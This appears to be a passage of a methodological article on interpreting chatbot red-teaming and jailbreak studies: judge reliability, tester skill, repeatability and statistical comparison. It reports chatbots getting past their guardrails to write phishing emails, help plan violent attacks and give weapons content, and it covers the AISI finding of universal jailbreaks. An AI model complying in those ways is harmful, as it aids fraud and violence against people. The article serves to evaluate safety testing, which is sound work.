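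Changing the judge can reverse a result. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues on two Claude models that are now outdated. A judge based on fixed rules put the attack's success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku went from looking safer than Sonnet to looking much less safe. They also cite Mei and colleagues, who scored another attack in two ways. A judge that searched for stock phrases found no successes on any model, while the judge that Mei's team proposed found success rates as high as 43%, even for GPT models. These gaps resemble the disagreement among the three automated judges that Nguyen and colleagues used.

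A judge may also make more mistakes on some models than on others. Andriushchenko's team noticed that both of their judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful help, but rarely made such mistakes on other models. Other researchers have found that AI judges can favour their own output. Mazeika and colleagues found that success rates fell as models wrote longer answers. Chouldechova and colleagues think the judges' error rates probably changed with length, since adding text to a harmful answer shouldn't usually make it harmless.

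Hate speech is especially difficult to score because people disagree about what it is. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared AI moderation systems and found that some flagged content that others allowed, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech*. If a tester used one of those systems as the judge, the success rate would partly depend on how that system classifies hate speech.

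Heiding and Lermen used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge all 240 answers in their guardrail test, including 40 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They say that Flash correctly identified difficult cases, but they give no error rates. Having two people rate the answers would have been a better check, and with a clear written rule and only 240 answers, it would have taken a day or so.

### Does a harmful answer help anyone?

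If a judge correctly finds that a chatbot complied, we know that the chatbot tried to help, but not whether its answer could cause harm. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicitly in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They measured whether models were willing to argue for harmful positions, and found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never did so on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. This is good evidence about the guardrails, but it doesn't show whether Gemini's arguments would persuade anyone.

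An answer helps an attacker only if it is correct, usable, and not as easy to get elsewhere. Testers rarely check any of this. A recipe with a wrong quantity may fail or injure the person following it, and most journalists couldn't spot the error. GAO's auditors had experts check their plans but didn't compare them with what a web search would find.

The terrorism pilot did include such a comparison. For each request, its organisers had an automated system run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a comparable time. They then graded how much the chatbot's answer added. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, they also considered whether the answer was accurate, since a confident but wrong answer helps nobody. About a third of all responses gave real assistance beyond an ordinary search. As 43% of responses were not full refusals,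 roughly a quarter of those apparently added little or nothing.

On weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available, and nine gave accurate operational content. These figures count any model with at least one bad answer, so they are a poor measure of how often the models failed. Two of the 27 were versions without their normal guardrails, which raises the overall rates slightly.

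The search comparison still depends on how good the searcher is, because a weak automated search would make chatbots look more dangerous and a very thorough one would make them look harmless. *Guardrails Under Test* also argues that a chatbot can be harmful without revealing one decisive fact. Over a long conversation, it could correct a misunderstanding, refine a plan and encourage someone to continue. The pilot sent each request only once, with no follow-up, so it couldn't measure this.

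### Phishing emails and real recipients

In 2025, Reuters reporters and Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, tested how chatbots' answers affected real people. The reporters asked six chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older Americans. The chatbots mostly refused when the fraudulent intent was obvious, but all complied after the reporters offered simple pretexts. The reporters then took several dozen emails written by five of the chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Heiding sent a selection to 108 older volunteers. About 11% clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study.

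This is much stronger evidence of harm than a screenshot of an email, because it shows that some people would fall for one. But a click is only the first step towards a loss. Heiding and Lermen call the people who clicked "compromised", although nobody gave away money or bank details, and some might have become suspicious on a page that asked for a card number.

Reuters also mentions, as a rough yardstick, that employees fell for 5.8% of the millions of simulated phishing emails that clients of Proofpoint, a security company, sent them in 2024. Reuters' 11% is a share of volunteers, most of whom received more than one email, so it isn't directly comparable with Proofpoint's share of emails. According to Heiding and Lermen, the volunteers received 268 emails and clicked in 12 of them, or 4.5%. The 95% interval for that rate, about 2.6% to 7.7%, includes Proofpoint's figure, and the real uncertainty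 is larger because the 268 emails were copies of only nine messages. Per email, then, the chatbots' messages did no better than ordinary test emails, although older volunteers and office workers may differ in how readily they click.

The experiment had no group that received emails written by people, so it can't show whether the chatbots made the scam more persuasive. In an earlier study, Heiding found that ChatGPT's emails could be as effective as human ones with university students. If that holds for older people, the main benefit to a criminal would be saving time and money, which a click rate doesn't measure.

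The click rate could also be higher or lower than it would be outside the experiment. Choosing the nine most convincing emails probably raised it, as Reuters acknowledges, though a criminal would choose in the same way. On the other hand, Heiding and Lermen point out that the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days, so they may have been more careful than usual.

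The results for individual chatbots show why compliance and harm need separate measures. ChatGPT wrote phishing emails, but volunteers clicked on none of the 33 they received. Claude was among the models least likely to help in Heiding and Lermen's separate guardrail test, yet one of its 22 emails drew a click. Meta AI's 91 emails drew 8 clicks, a rate of 8.8%. But zero clicks in 33 emails is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.7%, and a different choice of emails could have changed the chatbots' ranking. Reuters says the study wasn't designed to compare them.

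### Chatbots compared with search engines

NPR's 2026 experiment with NewsGuard had the comparison group that most informal tests lack. The researchers sent 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to both chatbots and the largest search engines. The chatbots debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time, and NPR found that they failed less often than the search engines people would otherwise use. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. Without the comparison, the chatbots' result could support a headline about chatbots failing to correct a quarter of foreign propaganda.

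NPR needed a definition of failure that could apply to both chatbots and search engines. An AI answer failed if it didn't challenge the false claim at all, for example if it accepted a question's false premise. A search engine failed if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information, so one accurate link was enough to pass. This rule was generous to the search engines, since a user might click only on a false link. The chatbots still did better, which makes that result more convincing.

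The poor result for AI summaries is less certain for the same reason. Google objected that many of its "failed" responses provided useful context and links for people to learn more. If those links were accurate, they would have counted in a search engine's favour, but the summary above them was apparently still marked as a failure. NPR had a good reason to treat the two differently, because many people read only the summary. Even so, part of the gap between summaries and search results may come from the scoring. Google showed a summary for all but three questions, while Microsoft's Bing showed one for fewer than half, so Bing's high failure rate is based on a small and possibly unusual group of questions.

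Google also said that the questions were rare and didn't represent normal use. That would be a serious objection to an estimate of how often ordinary users see propaganda, but NPR was testing what happens when someone looks up one of these claims. A different limitation is that all the questions were based on false narratives. A chatbot that disputed every premise would have done very well, and only questions with true premises about similar events could have shown that it was doing this.

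## How much does the result depend on who is testing?

Two people can pursue the same 20 goals with the same chatbot, score the answers by the same rule, and still get very different success rates, because one of them is better at getting past its guardrails. A success rate therefore depends on both the chatbot and the tester, although usually only the chatbot appears in headlines.

### Novices and experts

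A quick success by a novice suggests that the guardrails are weak, and an expert's failure is good evidence that they are strong. We learn little from a novice's failure, because novices often fail against weak guardrails too. An expert's success may only reflect the expert's skill.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be:

| Tester | Chance of success against weak guardrails | Chance of success against strong guardrails | What a success favours | What a failure favours |
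|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 1% | Weak, by 30 to 1 | Strong, by 1.4 to 1 |
| Expert | 95% | 40% | Weak, by 2.4 to 1 | Strong, by 12 to 1 |

Each ratio compares how likely a result is with weak guardrails and with strong ones. The novice fails 99% of the time against strong guardrails and 70% of the time against weak ones, so a failure is only about 1.4 times as likely if the guardrails are strong. GPT-5's 20 refusals in the NBC test have the same limitation, since a specialist might have got fewer refusals.

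A novice's success is strong evidence only if the answer was harmful, and a novice may be unable to judge that. The tester also has to be a real novice. GAO's investigators posed as beginners, but they had professional experience.

### What testers need to know

A tester can be an expert in one respect and a novice in another. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public testing events. The interviewees thought that testing required knowledge of AI, of the subject matter, and of the culture of the people affected.

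Knowledge of AI helps a tester guess where a system is likely to fail. Much of the skill is learning from each answer and adapting the next message. Singh and colleagues refer readers to *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), a study by Inie, Stray and Derczynski of people who red-team language models "in the wild", for an account of how people do this. But familiarity with AI can also make testers complacent, so they look only for the kinds of failure they already know.

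The people Singh and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much this knowledge should count. One complained that companies were recruiting untrained testers and asked why anyone should trust their results. Another, an algorithm auditor, felt that specialists like her were less representative than the ordinary people who would use the tools. Both have a point, because they are concerned with different threat models. Ordinary users are the right people to test what others like them will encounter, but they can't show what a specialist could do.

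A tester also needs to know the subject. One interviewee, discussing a medical AI system, asked, "how do I know what is right?" A tester without medical training may overlook dangerous advice because it seems sensible, or report good advice because it seems alarming. Not knowing the subject can therefore raise or lower the success rate, whereas not knowing about AI will mostly lower it.

Language and culture affect what testers ask and how they score the answers. AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the hacker convention DEF CON, held a trial at Howard University in July 2023. In its *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers writes that he couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) describes a testing event in Singapore that aimed to correct for red teaming's mostly Western focus. An English-only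 test is weak evidence about how the same guardrails work in Malay or Tamil.

### Time, persistence and pay

Many testers give up, and their reasons affect the result. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes an 11-challenge contest in which 217 of the 504 people who registered took part. HackerOne, a security company that co-ran the contest, reports that 98.2% of active teams completed the introductory task (corresponding to 213 of 217) and 34.1% completed the final one (74 of 217). The lower figure reflects persistence as well as difficulty, because a team that lost interest before the final task counts the same as one that spent hours on it and failed.

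Payment can motivate testers to keep trying. The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public contest with a prize pool of $171,800, which probably attracted more sustained effort than a reporter has time for. But payment can also encourage repetitive attempts. Singh and colleagues cite Anthropic's experience with crowdworkers, some of whom increased their earnings by reusing one template with different words filled in. Most of these attempts add little information because they are nearly identical.

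Contracts also affect what testers report. Some paid testers in the interviews did not tell the company that hired them about safety problems, because they feared a confidentiality agreement would then stop them from discussing those problems in public.

The result also depends on the testers' instructions. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to use their own judgment about what was harmful, which can reveal harms the company hadn't thought of. A list of harms gives more even coverage, but one interviewee noticed that testers with a list tend to stick to it, even when organisers encourage them to look further.

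### The DEF CON exercise

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested eight language models at DEF CON in Las Vegas. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' press release on Business Wire, lists the developers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. These models are long out of date, but few exercises have involved so many testers.

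Participants could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make an arithmetic mistake. Several challenges therefore tested accuracy rather than guardrails. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, participants had 50 minutes, or less than two and a half minutes per challenge for anyone who tried them all.

The published success rates are easy to misread. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, define a submission as a conversation that a participant sent in for grading because they believed they had completed the challenge. The graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions. The participants had 17,469 conversations in total, so the success rate depends heavily on the denominator:

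| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 2,702 / 6,384 | 42.3% |
| Conversations | 2,702 / 17,469 | 15.5% |
| Participants | 2,702 / 2,244 | 1.2 accepted submissions each |

The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, which doesn't match their totals. The figures would match if about 430 submissions were still ungraded, but that is a guess.

ITPro Today covered the organisers' full report in 2024 and gave success rates ranging from 76% for faulty maths to 20% for getting a chatbot to excuse human rights violations. These are shares of submissions, so the 76% means that when participants thought they had caught a chatbot making a maths mistake, the graders agreed about three-quarters of the time. It doesn't measure how often the chatbots got maths wrong. Someone who had ten conversations and submitted only the one that worked would have a success rate of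 100%. ITPro Today also gives 2,702 as the number of submissions, though in the slides this is the number accepted.

The same article reports that one well-known trick failed in all 580 tries. This is good evidence that the trick no longer worked on those models, but much weaker evidence about what an expert could have done by adapting to each model's answers.

Graders accepted 58 of the top three participants' 72 submissions, or 81%, compared with 42% of everyone else's. The top three averaged about 19 accepted submissions each, while the others averaged 1.2. Some of that gap is expected because the top three won by having high scores, and they may have spent more time or had some luck. Still, a report based only on the winners would have made the same eight models look much weaker than one based on a typical participant.

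The participants also chose which challenges to work on. The credit card challenge attracted 2,350 conversations, while the one about harmful behaviour in languages other than English attracted 414, or 2.4% of the total. A low number of successes in other languages could therefore reflect how few people tried.

The AI Village organiser reports that accepted submissions averaged 8.68 turns, against 10.29 for conversations overall. Persistence may still have helped. People who succeed early have no reason to continue, so successful conversations would tend to be shorter even if every extra turn improved the odds.

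The exercise can't separate the participants' skill from the models' weaknesses. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints parts of the organisers' report, in which they acknowledge that the data didn't identify the developers. Some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with additional safety layers. The overall rates average over all these models and systems, and over participants from experienced hackers to the 220 students whom one of the organisers had flown in.

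The next year's event required a different skill. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that participants reported flaws in a single model instead of looking for one-off bad answers from several. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 participants submitted evaluations of a model called OLMo. A panel that included members of OLMo's safety programme paid those who showed that the model's documentation needed to change. Someone who is good at provoking a shocking answer may still struggle to make that sort of case.

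### People and programs

The tester can also be a program that generates attacks, and its main advantage is volume. Singh and colleagues compare an early Google DeepMind study, which used a language model to write the test messages, with an early Anthropic study, which used crowdworkers. DeepMind tested about ten times as many messages. With that much data, its researchers could trace one offensive joke to the training material, where it appeared hundreds of times.

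Anthropic has warned that automated attacks may be less novel and creative than human ones, and one of the interviewees doubted that programs would ever match people's coverage. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel et al. (2024) also concluded from their work at Microsoft that automation helps to cover more of the possible risks but the human element remains crucial. These are the judgments of experienced practitioners. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give people and programs the same goals and systems and a comparable budget.

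The asymmetry between novices and experts also applies to programs. The complete success of Cisco's cheap program against DeepSeek R1 is damning because it took so little effort. The program succeeded much less often against OpenAI's o1, but that is weaker evidence of how well o1 would have withstood a skilled person.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models with their developers. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on a given model across a range of harmful requests, and it has found one for every system it has tested. Because its experts have succeeded every time, the strength of these systems can be compared by how long the experts needed, but not by whether they succeeded.

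The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a public vulnerability on the first system, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That description is too broad, because the institute also found large differences between developers and between subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that it took about 30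 minutes for the latest models from some developers and about five hours for those from others. If the two systems in the 40-fold comparison came from different developers, part of the gap may be due to that difference rather than to the six months between them.

A new model can look robust in its developer's own safety report even though people can quickly post examples of its toxic answers. Davies attributed this to the developer putting most of its effort into defending other subjects. A tester who tries only insults and one who tries only pathogens could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

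The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. But a novice doesn't have to develop one if an expert has already published it. The 10 minutes on the first system don't include the time somebody else spent discovering the vulnerability. Expert hours measure how hard it is to find a way through. After publication, everyone else may need only minutes to use it until the developer fixes the problem.

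### Measuring effort in a small test

An informal tester can measure effort too, by recording how long each person worked. Suppose five people of similar skill try to get a harmful answer from the same chatbot, with a limit of 8 hours each. Three succeed, after 1, 3 and 6 hours, and the other two reach the limit without success. Together they have worked

1 + 3 + 6 + 8 + 8 = 26 hours

for three successes. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the best estimate of the average time to a success is 26 / 3, or about 8.7 hours.

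If the testers had left out the two people who failed, the average would have been 10 / 3, or about 3.3 hours. That would have made the guardrails look much weaker, because it ignores the 16 hours those two people spent failing to get past them. Statisticians call these two results censored, because we know only that success would have taken each person more than 8 hours. Counting them as successes at 8 hours would also be wrong, and would give an average of 5.2 hours.

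With a constant chance per hour and an average time of T, the probability of success within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/T)

With T = 8.7, about 60% of testers should succeed within 8 hours, which matches the three out of five who did. With T = 3.3, the share would be 91%.

Three successes are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for the average time to a success runs from roughly 3 to 42 hours. If all five people had failed, the rule of three would still give a lower limit on that average. After 40 hours without a success, the success rate is probably below 3 / 40 per hour, so the average time is probably at least 13 hours for testers like these.

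For the same reason, the figure of 40 in the UK institute's comparison is much less exact than it looks. If 10 minutes and 7 hours each come from a single search, and the chance of success was constant throughout each search, the true ratio between the average times could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. This range probably overstates the uncertainty, because the first system had a publicly known weakness and the second needed a new attack, which suggests a real difference.

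The assumption of a constant chance of success does not hold for a group whose testers differ in skill. Suppose half of a large group would need 2 hours on average and the other half 50, so that a single average would describe neither half. In the first hour, the group succeeds about once per four hours of work. After 8 hours, nearly all the fast testers have finished, and those still working succeed about once per 33 hours, although no one has become worse at the task.

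A tester's chances of success can also change over time. Someone who begins with well-known attacks is most likely to succeed in the first few minutes, and then has to invent new ones. Another tester may learn how the chatbot behaves and do better in the sixth hour than in the first. The developer may restrict the account in the meantime. If the first person to succeed tells the others how, their times no longer count as separate evidence.

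Why testers stop also matters. With a limit set in advance, the two unsuccessful testers stop at 8 hours whether or not they are getting close. If testers instead quit when they feel they are getting nowhere, those who remain have better prospects, and the calculation will underestimate how long a typical tester needs.

The testers can avoid assuming a constant chance by reporting that one of the five had succeeded within 1 hour, two within 3 hours, and three within 6, and that the other two had not succeeded by the 8-hour limit. Readers also need to know who the five were, including their experience with AI, their knowledge of the subject, the languages they used, and whether they were paid.

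## Can the test be repeated, or used to rank systems?

A chatbot can refuse to answer a message in the morning and then answer it in the afternoon, even when the same tester sends it. Anyone who repeats a published test or compares two chatbots has to separate this variation from real differences between guardrails.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and drawing one at random. Each word affects the ones after it, so a different opening can lead to a completely different answer. Refusals may be especially sensitive to this, because research by Qi and colleagues, cited in *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), suggests that safety training mainly shapes the first few words of a response.

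The company can also change the model without telling users, or serve several models under one name. When Steel and colleagues tested chatbots in May and June 2026, their free ChatGPT account got a small model, GPT-5.3-mini, 93% of the time and the flagship GPT-5.5 the other 7%. Some conversations began on the flagship and later switched to a weaker model. Gemini's app also alternated between two models.

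People can reach most chatbots through an app or through a developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software. The app may add hidden instructions and extra filters. The developer interface usually has fewer of these and lets programmers choose settings that app users may never see. These settings can change how often attacks succeed. In Conley and Chang's test of 15 models, attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43% with it on.

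All four apps that Steel and colleagues tested can also draw on earlier conversations, so a refused request could affect later answers. The researchers found no references to earlier conversations in their transcripts, but memory could influence an answer without being mentioned in it. To rule this out, they would have needed a new account for every conversation, which the companies' checks against bots make impractical.

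Web search adds another source of variation, because a chatbot may find different pages from one day to the next or may not search at all.

Several of these causes can operate at once. Days after Reuters obtained phishing text from Gemini in 2025, the technology site Gadgets 360 tried to do the same and Gemini refused. Google had added safeguards in the meantime, which may explain the refusal, but Gadgets 360 may also have been less persuasive than Reuters, or just unlucky. If Gemini would have refused the same request half the time before the change and always refuses it now, a refusal is only twice as likely with the new safeguards as without them, so a single refusal is weak evidence that they worked. To isolate their effect, testers would have to send the same messages many times to both the old and new versions, which outsiders can't do once a company withdraws the old one.

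### How often do repeats disagree?

The audit by Steel and colleagues at McGill University gives some idea of how unstable results can be. They chose ten harmful goals from six categories in a Canadian online safety bill and pursued each in English and French. An open-source AI model played the attacker, adapting its messages over as many as 20 turns, and another model judged the replies. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both interfaces, and Meta AI only through its app. They ran each goal three times per language on every system, which gave 420 valid runs.

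In 27% of the 140 combinations, the three runs didn't all have the same outcome. When three runs split two to one, two of the three possible pairs have different outcomes, so across all combinations a second run would differ from the first about 18% of the time.

The attacker wrote new messages for each repeat, so the 18% mixes the chatbot's inconsistency with the attacker's, as the researchers acknowledge. The best comparison for identical messages is the earlier experiment on a small open model, where a single try disagreed with the majority of 20 repeats 7.5% of the time. That model ran without updates, accounts or web search, any of which could make a commercial chatbot less consistent.

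The results split in 50% of Gemini's combinations and 35% of ChatGPT's, but only 10% of Meta AI's and 5% of Claude's. This doesn't mean that Claude and Meta AI are more consistent in some further sense. A system that almost always refuses has few successes to disagree about. If every run against a chatbot had a 5% chance of success, three runs would split

3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 14%

of the time, which is close to Meta AI's figure.

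### The same chatbot through two interfaces

The audit also shows why a result from one interface may not hold for the other:

| Chatbot | Successful runs, developer interface | Successful runs, app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 5% |

The researchers couldn't tell why ChatGPT's app looked considerably safer than its developer interface. They tested GPT-5.3-chat through the developer interface, while the app mostly served GPT-5.3-mini, so the gap could come from the app's extra guardrails or from the different model. They also reached the developer interface through a broker, OpenRouter, which may have handled requests differently from OpenAI's own service.

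Chance could also explain some of the gap. Each percentage comes from 60 runs, made up of 20 combinations of goal and language tried three times each. ChatGPT's repeats agreed often enough to put ρ, the similarity of outcomes within a combination, at about 0.5. By the design effect formula, 60 such runs provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. With 30 independent runs per interface, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 16.

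For Gemini and Claude, the app did slightly worse than the developer interface, but only by a few runs. Claude's rates of 2% and 7%, for example, are one and four successes out of 60.

Gemini's model, accessed through the developer interface, failed in 77% of English runs and 47% of French ones. Steel and colleagues consider this gap too large to be noise, which seems overconfident. The 30 runs in each language covered only ten goals, and this was the largest gap in seven such comparisons, so some of it is probably due to chance.

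During the audit, Google released a new version of the Gemini model, and the researchers repeated the entire developer-interface test on it. The overall success rate hardly changed, moving from 58% to 62%. Within categories, the changes were much larger:

| Category | Older Gemini model | Newer Gemini model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Cyberbullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
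| Terrorism (English only) | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Non-consensual intimate images | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The newer model also offered a crisis line or similar resource in 9 of the 12 self-harm runs, up from 2. Someone who repeated only one part of the test would have reported either a big improvement on self-harm or a sharp decline on cyberbullying. These counts are small, and all six cyberbullying runs had the same goal, so the individual changes are uncertain. But a stable overall rate doesn't guarantee that the guardrails have stayed the same.

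Repeating a test like this doesn't have to be expensive. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on access to commercial models, although they also had a university computer to run the attacker.

### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. The second, measurement validity, is that each observed rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

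They explain the first condition by returning to their clinical trial. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years for the new treatment but after three for the standard one, the comparison would be unfair however many patients they included, because the second group would have had an extra year in which to die.

In the same analogy, the second condition would fail if both hospitals followed their patients for three years but one lost track of many patients who died. Both hospitals would be measuring the same quantity, but one measurement would be wrong.

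A chatbot test violates the first condition if testers give one system more attempts than another or pursue different goals on different systems. It violates the second if the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on another. GAO was right not to rank its four platforms, because it pursued different goals on them.

A comparison can also mislead when a tester refines the wordings on one chatbot and then sends them to another. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target itself, from transfer attacks, developed on a different system. If a tester adapts messages to Claude's replies and then pastes the best ones into Grok, Claude has faced a direct attack and Grok a transfer attack. Grok may look safer only because the tester didn't adapt the messages to its replies.

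Judge bias can't easily explain a very large gap between two systems' reported success rates. If the systems have the same true success rate, the gap is a weighted average of the differences between them in the judge's true positive and false positive rates, so it can't exceed the larger difference. For equally safe systems to show a 60-point gap, the judge's true positive rate or false positive rate would have to differ by at least 60 points between them. A 5-point gap requires a difference of only 5 points, which is quite plausible.

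This limit applies to the judge's error rates for whole runs. These can be much higher than its error rates for single replies, because mistakes add up over a conversation as they do over retries. Steel and colleagues had people review the judged transcripts and reported that errors were rare.

### How many requests does a comparison need?

Suppose chatbot A truly answers 20% of harmful requests and chatbot B answers 40%. By the usual convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, while reporting a difference between equally safe systems no more than 5% of the time. The number of requests needed for each system is approximately

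n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, and 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% requirements. For A and B this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 80 requests per system.

| True rates | Requests needed per system |
|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | About 20 |
| 20% and 40% | About 80 |
| 20% and 30% | About 290 |
| 20% and 25% | About 1,100 |

Informal testers often use 20 requests. That is enough to tell 20% from 60%, but a test of A and B with 20 requests each would detect the difference between them only about 28% of the time. B would still usually have the higher count, but in most tests the gap would be small enough to be due to chance.

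When a test this small does find a statistically significant difference, the observed difference is usually larger than the true one. With 20 requests per chatbot, the observed gap generally has to reach about 30 percentage points to be significant, but the true gap between A and B is only 20 points.

Sending the same requests to both chatbots can help a lot. Some requests are easy to get any chatbot to answer and others are hard, so if A and B get different requests, one may get more of the easy ones. When the requests are the same, the tester can look only at those the chatbots handled differently.

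Suppose a tester sends the same 40 requests to chatbots A and B. A answers 8, and B answers those 8 and 8 more, so B does worse on eight requests and better on none. If the two were equally safe, all eight differences would favor the same chatbot about 1 time in 128. If the tester had sent each chatbot a different set of 40 requests, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 20.

In the best case, where B answers everything that A answers, matching cuts the number of requests needed from about 80 to about 40. If the two chatbots' weaknesses are unrelated, matching doesn't reduce the number. The tester should also alternate between the chatbots on the same days, so that an update or a tired tester doesn't affect only one of them.

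### Ten chatbots and a teenage attacker

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published *Killer Apps*, a test of ten chatbots run with CNN. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that the researchers ran 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, using fake user profiles that included minors. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes the profiles as those of 13-year-old boys. According to the security association ASIS International, the prompts contained clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men hostile to women.

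Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses.

The researchers must have counted several responses per scenario, because 17 out of 18 would be 94%, not 97%. Responses within a scenario are probably alike, so a cautious reader would treat each chatbot as having had 18 trials. A score of 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 82%, so Perplexity and Meta AI are indistinguishable on this test.

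Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* gives a refusal rate of 68%, apparently for Claude. If that is right, Claude helped in at most 32% of responses, or about 6 scenarios out of 18, and its true rate of helping could be up to 59%. Even on these cautious assumptions, Claude did much better than Perplexity. A judge would have had to treat the two chatbots extremely differently to produce the gap of at least 68 points.

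The count of eight in ten is less robust because it depends on a 50% cutoff. Chatbots that helped 51% and 49% of the time would fall on opposite sides of it, though 18 scenarios are too few to tell them apart. CCDH's summary describes the eight as "regularly willing" to assist, which could cover very different rates.

The conditions may also have differed between chatbots. Claude requires users to affirm that they are at least 18, as Steel and colleagues note, so an account there couldn't openly belong to a 13-year-old. A company might restrict its chatbot's answers if it knows the user is a child, but Claude's good result couldn't have come from the account's stated age. This makes the result harder to dismiss, but it also means the chatbots weren't all tested in quite the same situation.

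The rankings also don't cover every threat. The hints about violent motives gave the chatbots a reason to refuse. A careful attacker would leave those hints out, and the chatbot best at noticing them might not be the best at resisting someone who hides their motives.

### Cisco's ranking of 15 models

Conley and Chang, of the technology company Cisco, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in conversations where the attacker could adapt. Success rates ran from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. The researchers divided the models into three bands:

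| Band | Models | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| High | Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning off), Gemini 3 Pro | 73% to 88% |
| Intermediate | Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning on), Nova Micro, Nova Lite, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 | 23% to 43% |
| Lower | Five Claude models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Nova 2 Lite | 8% to 16% |

The test comprised 6,986 attacks in only 1,456 conversations, or nearly five attacks per conversation. Each model faced an average of about 466 attacks across 97 conversations. Conley and Chang calculated their error bars as if all the attacks were independent, so the bars are too narrow if attacks in the same conversation tend to have the same outcome.

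This matters at the border between the lowest two bands, where GPT-5.2 scored 23.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.2%. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance with 466 independent attacks on each model, but would arise about one time in five with 97. The correct number of independent attacks is somewhere between these, so the division between the two bands is doubtful. Within the lowest band, the Claude models scored 11% to 16%, and their order is hardly worth reporting.

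The division between the top band and the systems below it is much better supported. Gemini 3 Pro's 73% is 30 points above the best-defended Grok setting and about 60 points above most of the Claude models. Those differences are far too large to be due to chance, even with 97 trials per model, and only an implausibly biased judge could account for the 60-point gap. The 45-point effect of reasoning mode on the same Grok model is similarly well supported.

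Conley and Chang chose their prompts partly for their high success rates. If those prompts had mostly worked on one company's earlier models, that company's newer models would be at a disadvantage. This could move a model up or down by several places, though it is unlikely to account for a gap of 60 points. The ranking covers only models reached through the developer interface, without the filters and instructions that the finished apps add.

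Their comparison of single messages with longer conversations is harder to interpret. The success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7% when the attacker could continue the conversation, but the rate for Nova Lite fell from 64% to 29%. An attacker who can continue should do at least as well as one limited to a single message, so the fall suggests that the two tests measured different things. One counted prompts and the other counted attacks within conversations, so the difference between their rates fails the condition of conceptual coherence. Each test's ranking may still be informative by itself.

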